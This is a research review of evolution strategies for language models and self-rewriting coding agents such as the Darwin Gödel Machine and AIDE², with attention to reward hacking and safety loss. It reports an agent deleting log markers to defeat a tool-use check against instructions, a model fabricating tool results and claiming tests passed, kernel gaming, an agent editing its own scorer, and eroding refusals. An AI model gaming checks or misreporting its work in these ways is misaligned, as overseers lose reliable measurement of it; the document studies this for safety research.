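zₙ     =  (Rₙ − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores
θ      ←  θ + α × (1/N) Σ zₙ εₙ
```

Here εₙ is a list of normally distributed random numbers, one for each weight, while σ sets the amount of noise and α sets the step size. Each update moves the model's weights towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the others. The algorithm then discards all the copies.

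On average, this moves the model in the direction that most increases

```
J(θ)   =  average of R(θ + σ ε) over random ε
∇J(θ)  =  (1/σ) × average of R(θ + σ ε) ε
```

The mathematics is the same as for the policy gradient, except that the method samples weights instead of outputs. It maximises J, the average score of the noisy copies, which can differ a good deal from R, the score of the model itself.

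A model with a single weight shows why this might matter for gaming. Suppose an exploit scores 10 if the weight is within 0.1σ of one value, honest behaviour scores 6 if the weight is within 2σ of a different value, and everything else scores 0.

| Behaviour | Score without noise | Average score of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile exploit | 10 | 0.8 |
| Honest behaviour | 6 | 5.7 |
| Exploit as robust as the honest behaviour | 10 | 9.5 |

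A method that optimizes only the score measured without noise selects the fragile exploit over the honest behaviour. An evolution strategy selects the honest behaviour instead, but it does not select against the robust exploit. In a large model, a behaviour is robust if it persists when noise is added to all the weights at once.

### Training a model to be brief

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method needed only 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on much smaller models. One experiment rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for short answers and compared the results with those from GRPO. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so it ignored whether the answer was right.

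The researchers trained the models on two prompts, "3 + 5" and a question about whether penguins can fly, and tested them on eight others, such as the capital of France, with 20 answers to each. They ran each setting four times. For GRPO they also varied β, the strength of the KL penalty. In the table, the reward is rescaled so that higher is better, and the KL divergence is from the original model.

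| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

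With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy, which had no penalty, never did this and reached a similar reward. With the smaller amount of noise, it also stayed much closer to the original model than GRPO did at any setting in the table. With more noise, its KL divergence was 0.813, slightly below GRPO's 0.861 without a penalty. The averages exclude runs that gamed the reward, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not, and the table does not show how many were excluded.

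Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO explores by sampling every token at random, which gives it many chances to find a rewarded symbol. An evolution strategy optimises a whole neighbourhood of models, and the models near one that games the reward usually do not score well. They acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for the mechanism.

### How well the explanation holds up

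The eight clean runs are weak evidence by themselves. A method that gamed the reward in 30% of runs would still produce eight clean ones about 6% of the time.

The reward also didn't favour nonsense over correct answers. The shortest correct answer to "3 + 5" has one character, so any single symbol scores as well as "8". The experiment therefore tested which of two equally rewarded behaviours each method would find. It can't show that evolution strategies avoid an exploit that scores higher than answering correctly.

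The models also produced answers differently during training, since the noisy copies always chose their most likely next token while GRPO sampled. A rare symbol could therefore earn a reward under GRPO whenever it came up, but under the evolution strategy it had to become some copy's first choice. This fits the first explanation, but it means that the decoding rule might explain the result even if the neighbourhood had no effect.

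GRPO's performance also depends heavily on how researchers set it up. On Countdown, a task that asks for a sum that reaches a target number, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% accuracy for the evolution strategy with Qwen-2.5-1.5B and at most 14.8% for GRPO. With the same model, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported 53.0% for the evolution strategy and 56.4% for GRPO in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). The two papers measured accuracy differently, but the ranking of the methods also reversed. If the choice of GRPO implementation can affect accuracy this much, it may well affect how often GRPO leads to reward hacking. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the original work, described the evolution strategy as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics in a March 2026 post, *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which is a more modest claim than the original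 paper's.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, November 2026), also from Cognizant's laboratory, complicates the second explanation. The researchers found that a model can keep improving while every noisy copy of it scores worse than the model itself. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a fixed set of 800 small Sudoku puzzles. By the end, copies with the usual amount of noise scored several standard deviations below the model they were copied from.

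An update can improve the model even when every noisy copy scores worse than the original. With billions of weights, all the noise vectors have almost the same length, so they do about the same amount of damage. Suppose the model scores 50 and four copies score 42, 39, 41 and 38. All four are worse, but the differences between them still show which directions are better. The update averages the noise of 30 copies, and most of the random part cancels. In Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model, with the learning rate α set to half the noise scale σ, the remaining random part lowers the score by only 1/120 as much as the noise lowers an average copy's score. If the average copy loses 10 points, the update loses about 0.08, so a small gain in the right direction is enough to outweigh the loss. With less noise, copies sometimes beat the original, but training progressed more slowly.

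An evolution strategy can thus raise the average score of a neighbourhood and still end at a point that is much better than its surroundings. The honest models in the brevity experiment may not have had good neighbours, and a behaviour is not necessarily robust just because this method found it. The model a developer releases is also never one of the scored copies, so overseers can learn little about it from a log of the copies' scores unless the developer scores the model too, which takes one extra evaluation per round.

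More direct tests would be easy to run. Researchers could take a GRPO model that has learned to output nonsense, add noise to its weights and see whether its reward falls faster than an honest model's. They could also continue training it with an evolution strategy to see whether it stops outputting nonsense. To separate the effects of exploration and averaging, they could use a hybrid such as ESRL, described in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), which generates answers from noisy copies of the model but updates the model with a gradient-based objective.

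Some exploits would probably survive the noise. *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) describes a simulated fluid wave whose length came from the size of the simulation box, a solution that "scores well and controls nothing". The project used gradient training and then an evolution strategy, so the case is not evidence against either method in particular. But the flaw was in the simulation, and a slightly different controller could probably have exploited it equally well.

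### Weight drift and forgetting

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the training. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had.

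In April 2026, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained the size of this drift. Most directions in the space of weights have almost no effect on the reward. Along those directions the update is pure noise, and the model takes a random walk. After T steps with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

```
distance²  ≈  α² T d / N
```

The reward does not appear in the formula. In the main experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and the model had about 4 billion weights. The formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400 steps, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

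Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, replied in August that such drift need not cause forgetting.

| Study | Training | Drift relative to GRPO | Effect of the evolution strategy on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Countdown, 500 steps | about 1,000 times | HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues | four tasks in turn, 100 steps each | 87 to 107 times | general knowledge fell by 3.7 points, instruction-following rose by 2.2 |
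| Ba and colleagues | mathematics, one or two passes through the data | 41 to 44 times | little change on average |

The ratios seem to differ mainly because GRPO moved the weights by different amounts. If Abdi and colleagues used the standard α of 0.0005 and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 79 for their evolution strategy, close to the 87 that Hoy and colleagues measured after one task. GRPO would then have moved the weights only about 0.08 in Abdi and colleagues' January study, compared with 1.0 in Hoy and colleagues' April study. GRPO's distance depends on the learning rate, the length of training and any KL penalty, which Hoy and colleagues had switched off. Ba and colleagues divide each distance by the size of the original weights, but this cancels out of the ratio. A ratio of 1,000 therefore does not mean that an evolution strategy did more damage than one with a ratio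 of 40.

Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. Their evidence that models keep their other abilities relies partly on Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. This is a poor measure of forgetting on multiple-choice tests, because 32 random guesses among four options would almost always include the correct one. Single-answer accuracy is more informative, and it supports their claim that models keep these abilities. Averaged over five unrelated tasks, it changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points in the three models they trained on school mathematics. GRPO did slightly better, with changes of +0.7 to +2.3 points.

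Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights in random directions, its general abilities declined much as they did along the evolution strategy's path. Random directions don't depend on the training data, so overfitting can't explain that decline. Drift seems to be harmless up to some distance and harmful beyond it. The formula suggests that taking fewer or smaller steps, or using more copies, would limit drift. When Hoy and colleagues trained for 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model forgot earlier tasks much more.

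### Side effects outside the training task

The low KL divergence in the brevity experiment applied only to short question-answering prompts similar to those in training. Hoy and colleagues also measured the divergence on other tasks. After training on Countdown, the evolution strategy changed the model's answers on that task less than GRPO did (a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38). But across the whole training sequence, the evolution strategy's changes on other tasks averaged 53% of its changes on the task being trained, compared with 23% for GRPO. The figures varied widely between the three runs.

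None of these comparisons measured whether the trained models still refused harmful requests, or whether they deceived users, flattered them or behaved differently when they recognised a test. The closest measurement is the instruction-following test, on which the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. That is mildly encouraging, but a model that gets better at following instructions can also become less likely to refuse harmful ones.

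In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues, studied how varied models' answers are after training. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO-style reinforcement learning. The GRPO-style models often did better with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, usually from two upwards, the models trained with the evolution strategy solved more problems, because reinforcement learning had concentrated on fewer kinds of answer. Ba and colleagues found the same pattern. This variety could help or harm safety, since a model that keeps its rare correct answers may also keep rare harmful ones, which best-of-n sampling with a faulty scorer could select.

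Evolution strategies may be useful for some safety training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model's statements about its own knowledge to agree with its answers. The reward depends on two separate outputs together, which is awkward for standard training on individual examples, but evolution strategies can handle it because they need only one score for each copy of the model.

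### Are evolved networks easier to interpret?

Some researchers suspect that evolution produces networks with a clearer internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed. For comparison, the researchers used gradient training to make networks of the same design reproduce the same pictures.

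The networks produced nearly identical pictures but worked differently. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without altering the rest. Similar changes to the gradient-trained network distorted several features at once. The paper calls this a "fractured entangled representation" because the network splits one concept across several places and mixes unrelated concepts together. If large models have the same problem, they will be harder to understand and correct.

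The comparison covers a handful of tiny networks, which differ in more than whether selection produced them. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and its visitors had no target picture in mind. When Brian Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder images as fixed targets for the same evolutionary algorithm in 2011, it mostly failed to reproduce them. The tidy structure may therefore come from open-ended choice and gradual growth, and evolution towards a fixed score may not produce it.

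Evolution strategies for language models start from weights that gradient training produced, and they keep the scoring function and the network's architecture fixed. The changes they make look harder to interpret than GRPO's. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while the evolution strategy left only 2% to 4% almost unchanged. An auditor comparing a model before and after training would have to find the meaningful changes among billions of random ones. Ba and colleagues could undo most of the smaller changes with little loss of performance on the training task, which might help the auditor. In their smallest Qwen model, though, undoing 92% of the changes still left the weights about 26 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did.

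## Agents that rewrite their own code

People can read an agent's code, unlike evolved weights. Several research groups now run loops whose candidates are coding agents, and in some of these loops each agent writes its own successors. The candidate is then also the proposer, so an edit selected in one round can change how the agent makes later edits. Sampling from the proposer in advance reveals less about such a loop, because the proposer will have changed after a few rounds. The score also helps determine which agent writes the next edits.

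In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. *Goedel Machines* argues that such rewrites would be globally optimal, within the limits of what a formal system can prove. In practice, nobody can prove that a change such as a new testing tool will help a coding agent, because the effect depends on the model and the task. Current systems use a test score instead of a proof, so they have all the problems of imperfect scorers.

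### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Python program that gives the model two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and overwrites files. The model's weights never change. The loop then creates 80 new agents, each in five steps:

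1. The loop picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its benchmark score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and edits its own program, which produces the child.
4. The loop tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
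5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Suppose the first step weighted each agent by its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children would have a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children would have a weight of 0.30, so the loop would pick the weaker agent three times as often. This gives low-scoring agents a chance to produce better descendants. The best agent's lineage included two children that scored lower than their parents.

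On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The second gain is nearly a third smaller, as the winner's curse would predict.

A programmer might have made many of the same edits. The agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result. The changes also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. With that model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. When the original agent wrote all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the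 agents got better at improving themselves.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and kept the archive and the rules for choosing parents outside the code that agents could edit. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check meant to measure its performance.

### Defeating a check for invented tool use

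When the context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to look for agents that avoided this.

Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the log. A checking function searched the model's own text for those markers, where they would mean the model had imitated a tool call. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding imitation and, once they had managed that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was an average over three tasks.

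The best honest agent, number 96, scored 1.67 out of 2. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after two edits to the original. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking function could not detect the tool results that the model could still invent.

The agents could not see the checking function while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see it, so hiding the function reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The function relied on evidence produced by code that the agents could edit, even though they could not edit the function itself. Recording tool use in a separate program would have blocked this exploit.

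The edit replaced the markers with a neater record of each tool call, under a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know how the check worked might easily have approved it as routine tidying. The loop would meanwhile have favoured agent 114 as a parent over honest agents with the same number of children.

### Choosing parents and widening what agents can edit

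Other systems choose parents differently. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which has the agent with the best benchmark result write the next edit. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score does not reliably predict how much it can still improve. Their system rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes a loop that uses the same rule, with a frozen evaluator doing the scoring.

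Rating agents by their descendants' scores should make a single lucky score matter less. But if one descendant games the scorer, its ancestors' ratings could also rise, leading the search to breed more agents from the branch where the exploit appeared.

Later work also changed what agents may edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure designed for coding turns test logs into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the program that agents can rewrite. In one task, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. Accuracy on test papers rose from zero to 71%, but the first agent scored zero only because it had not given its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

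More importantly, Zhang and colleagues found that agents evolved on paper review and robotics were better than the original agent at improving another agent, which grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the original agent typically produced no improvement, while the evolved agents produced substantial gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the program that writes edits. This is direct evidence that an improvement process got better, but only with fixed models, tasks and scorers. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed, except in a preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues say the result doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement.

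### AIDE² and its hidden grade

AIDE², from Weco AI, applies the idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one search inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a visible score. It edits the code until a fixed budget runs out, then returns one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one.

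```
visible score:  guides the research agent while it works on a task
hidden grade:   average score of its final solutions on data it never sees
outer loop:     keep the rewritten agent only if its hidden grade is higher
```

The tasks come from machine learning, algorithm design and the design of agent harnesses. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

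Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so the main run improved an agent without changing the proposer, the agent that writes the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues tested the fully recursive version separately by using the agent from step 47 as the proposer. Over three runs of 50 steps each, the final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent as proposer and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs varied too much to tell which proposer was better.

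The hidden grade clearly affected which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so a loop that selected on visible scores would have accepted them. But the grade is hidden only from the research agents, and the outer loop uses it to select rewrites in every round, so the final grade of 0.778 probably includes some luck. Benchmarks that played no part in selection provide better evidence.

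| Agent | Programming contests | Machine-learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Research code | Gaming on kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 | 55% |
| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 | 39% |
| Agent from step 85 (final) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 | 39% |

Higher is better in every column except the last. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four performance benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

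### Why gaming fell

The last column measures specification gaming on GPU kernels, which the selection tasks did not include. The researchers followed the design of Weco's earlier KernelBench experiments, with 20 steps per search. They counted a kernel as gaming if it was more than 2% faster on its own but crashed or kept less than half of its speedup when used to train GPT-2 or one of two image models.

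The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the percentages correspond to 21 cases of gaming for the starting agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-built one. If the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the starting and final agents about one time in 20. They may not be fully independent, since the same kernel can appear with more than one model. The three-case gap between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be due to chance.

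The way the gaming rate is defined could also explain its fall, because an agent that produced fewer fast kernels would have a lower rate even if it was no more honest. All the evolved agents tested come from a single lineage, so another run might not show the same fall. The researchers work for a company that sells such agents, which is another reason for independent replication.

Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites reduced gaming. One candidate is a sentence that the final agent adds to every prompt for writing code, with a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions. Another rewrite, a penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores, can't be the cause because it never changed which solution the agent chose. Adding only the reminder sentence to the starting agent's prompts would be an easy way to test this. If gaming fell by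 a similar amount, developers could get most of the benefit without evolving the agent.

The fall is compatible with the earlier finding that gaming increases as a search on visible scores goes on. Within a run, the research agent keeps changes that raise its visible score, but between runs AIDE² compares whole agents on hidden scores. Suppose one agent's solutions score 0.90 on visible data and 0.60 on hidden data, while another's score 0.80 and 0.70. A loop that selected on visible scores would keep the first agent, but AIDE² keeps the second. This favours agents that are less easily misled by their visible scores, but gaming can still increase within a run. The final agent gamed nearly a third of the kernel tests after only 20 steps.

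To find out whether the hidden grade caused the improvement, researchers could repeat the experiment with an outer loop that selects on visible scores.

### When an agent repairs its scorer

One of the final agent's changes affected the hidden scoring. A bug in one task's scoring script made every test case crash if a single case failed. The agent's patch let the remaining cases run, and the agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

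The repair appears to be correct, but it would also have raised the agent's grade by letting a solution that failed one case earn credit for the others. A loop that uses only grades can't distinguish this patch from one that marks failed cases as passed. It is worrying that an agent under test could affect its own hidden score at all. Agent 114 had a similar opportunity when it removed the markers from its log.

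Edits of this kind should need approval from a person who understands the scorer, however harmless the agent's description sounds. A safer arrangement would keep the scoring code where agents can't change it and let them report suspected bugs. After fixing a bug, developers should also rescore earlier agents, because otherwise a patched agent competes against scores that the bug lowered. This may explain part of AIDE²'s rise from 0.703 to 0.778, though the four outside benchmarks don't depend on the faulty script.

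### Overfitting to the benchmark

Other self-improvement loops have produced gains that largely disappear on new tasks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Cloud researchers, evolved harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks, with another model judging the agent's documents. It then tested the evolved harnesses on 40 more legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

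| Harness | Legal tasks used for selection | Other legal tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Ordinary evolution | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness, an earlier method | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness evolved a harness with 730 words of instructions that largely restated how the judge graded legal documents. Meta-Harness did as well as RRSI on the 40 other legal tasks, but gained only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 3.9 for RRSI. Those 40 tasks did not expose the overfitting because knowing how the judge grades also raises scores on held-out tests with the same judge and type of document. The instructions named no specific task, so a search for leaked answers would have found nothing either. To detect such overfitting, developers need a test with a different scorer as well as different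 tasks.

Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI) starts by allowing up to three or four edits per candidate and ends by allowing only one, which makes it easier to tell what caused a gain. A critic model rejects edits that contain names or answers from the benchmark. The loop estimates the noise in its scores by rerunning the unchanged harness, requires larger gains from edits that use more computation, and flags for deletion parts that have stopped helping. On the legal tasks, RRSI accepted only four edits from 32 candidates.

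The average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 41.9 without the limits on proposals, and to 41.0 without the rules for accepting candidates. The critic may have contributed little. In the coding experiment, it rejected outright only one of the 38 candidates it screened, and that was because the proposer had mislabelled the edit. A second run of the whole search on the legal tasks averaged 43.7 on the other benchmarks, so the main result doesn't depend on one lucky search.

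*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which evolved harnesses transferred only partly to new tasks. AIDE²'s better results may be partly due to its more varied tasks and its use of hidden data for selection, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Losing safety while gaining skill

A harness that performs well on new tasks may still be less safe than the one it replaced. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined four ways agents change themselves, only one of which involves selection among scored candidates.

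| What changes | How it changes | Selection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | trains on tasks it wrote itself | no | safety scores fell for every model tested |
| Memory | adds lessons from past tasks to the prompt | no | refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | writes tools and reuses them | no | unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of cases on average |
| Workflow | searches for a better sequence of steps | yes | refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

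In the model experiments, one method trained a model to solve coding problems it had invented. Shao and colleagues tested the model's safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised the share of safe responses in one such model only from 59.5% to 62.75%. An agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites after training on a curriculum built around its own failures.

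The memory result came from a coding agent that summarised what it had learned from ordinary software tasks. Its weights did not change, yet harmful requests succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat the memories only as references brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%. In a second experiment, researchers gave models invented histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. Leading models then repeated such actions in over 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment shows that models are susceptible to bad lessons, but not how often agents learn them in practice.

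In the tool experiments, agents first wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task that called for more care, such as unpacking an archive that contained a malicious file path. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. When agents considered adopting public code with hidden malicious parts, even the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. These experiments don't compare the agents before and after evolution, so they can't show that evolution made the agents less safe.

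The workflow experiment used AFlow, which searches a tree of possible workflows and scores each on programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three separate attempts at a task and then had a model combine them or choose between them. This model tended to prefer more detailed answers, which for a harmful request could mean the more harmful ones. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt refuses independently with a probability of 0.363 and the final step picks any answer over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

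```
0.363³ ≈ 0.048
```

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so this is probably not the whole explanation. But it shows how a workflow selected for coding skill can reduce refusals even when no step looks dangerous. An instruction to consider safety in the final step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

The workflow result comes from one model and one search, so it is limited evidence about selection. The model and memory results show that agents can also become less safe without selection between candidates.

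### How a shortcut becomes permanent

The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one unsafe action can affect later systems. A coding agent finishes a repair by bypassing a permission check. If the agent keeps no record, the shortcut affects only that task. But if the scorer checks only whether the repair worked, the shortcut gets a high score, and the agent may save it as a general repair skill without noting when it was acceptable. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks, and a new model trained on records of those tasks may learn the shortcut too. Deleting the original record would then no longer remove the behaviour.

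The example is hypothetical, but experiments have demonstrated parts of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave its highest score to an agent that had defeated a check. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed within a few rounds. None of the experiments described here traces a single shortcut from selection to a newly trained model.

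Self-rewriting agents add another risk, because they may change the rules for accepting updates. An unsafe skill affects only the tasks that use it, but a weaker test for new skills can let in many more. Gong and colleagues recommend including security checks in the selection criteria, so that the loop rejects a shortcut before any descendant can inherit it. They also propose measuring each accepted update with the same reference evaluator before and after:

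```
change in risk  =  risk of new version − risk of old version
```

Keeping the evaluator fixed matters because a more lenient one could make the new version look safer than it is.

When several descendants use the same shortcut, they may have inherited it, or the language model behind them may have generated it independently each time, much as the models in the EvoTrace records kept restoring lines they had deleted. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing the shortcut from an ancestor, rerunning the loop from that point and testing the new descendants.

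## Search without a fixed objective

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents that score lower than their parents, because a weak agent can have strong descendants. Some researchers go further and stop selecting for the final goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that the steps towards a difficult goal, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal, so selecting for closeness to the goal discards them.

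Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its score is its straight-line distance from the exit. One corridor ends at a wall 2 metres from the exit, while the real route first leads to a corner 12 metres away. A loop that keeps the robots nearest the exit will fill its population with robots stuck at the wall. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, instead rewards behaviour unlike anything in the archive:

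```
novelty of x  =  average distance from x's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the archive
```

In the maze, the search could record a robot's behaviour as the place where it stops. Once the archive contains many robots at the wall, stopping there scores almost nothing, while reaching the far corner scores well. The search spreads through the maze until some robot finds the exit, even though the score does not depend on the exit. This works in a small maze, but a search through all possible programs could go on finding useless differences forever.

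### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, scores candidates while preserving variety among them. The engineer divides possible behaviours into a grid, and the archive keeps the highest-scoring candidate found so far in each cell.

```
put some starting candidates in the grid
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = random candidate from the grid
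    child  = mutate(parent)
    score the child and work out which cell it belongs in
    if that cell is empty, or the child beats its occupant:
        put the child in the cell
```

Here is an invented grid for GPU kernels, where each number is a speedup:

| | Low memory use | High memory use |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Long program | empty | 1.6 |

A short, low-memory child with a speedup of 1.4 replaces the program in its cell, which had a speedup of 1.2. A short, high-memory child with a speedup of 1.8 is discarded because its cell already holds a program with a speedup of 2.0. The loop stores a long, low-memory child with a speedup of 0.7, even though it is slower than the original code, because its cell is empty. Later changes to that child may produce a better program. AlphaEvolve's archive borrows from this method.

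### Systems that invent their own tasks

A search can also vary the problems its agents train on. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes POET, a 2019 system that pairs each simulated walking agent with its own obstacle course. POET mutates the courses while the agents train and occasionally moves an agent to a different course. Some agents eventually solve courses that direct training on the same course could not solve, because they learned the necessary skills on other courses. POET runs out of new challenges once its agents can handle every terrain its course generator can produce.

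Richer generators have the opposite problem, since they can produce endless tasks that differ only trivially, such as walking 10 metres and then 10.1. OMNI, a 2023 system from a group that included Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. Because the model was trained on a large amount of human writing, its judgments partly reflect what people consider worthwhile.

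### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers call a search open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, give a precise version in what is otherwise a position paper. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be programs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict artifact T. If loss(t, T) is the observer's expected error, the system is open-ended for that observer when

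```
novelty:       for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has  loss(t, T′) > loss(t, T)
learnability:  whenever t < t′ < T,  loss(t′, T) < loss(t, T)
```

Novelty means that if an observer stops studying a sequence of artifacts, there will always be later ones that are harder to predict. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer knows the picture is random, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. Learnability means that studying more of the sequence always makes later artifacts easier to predict. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

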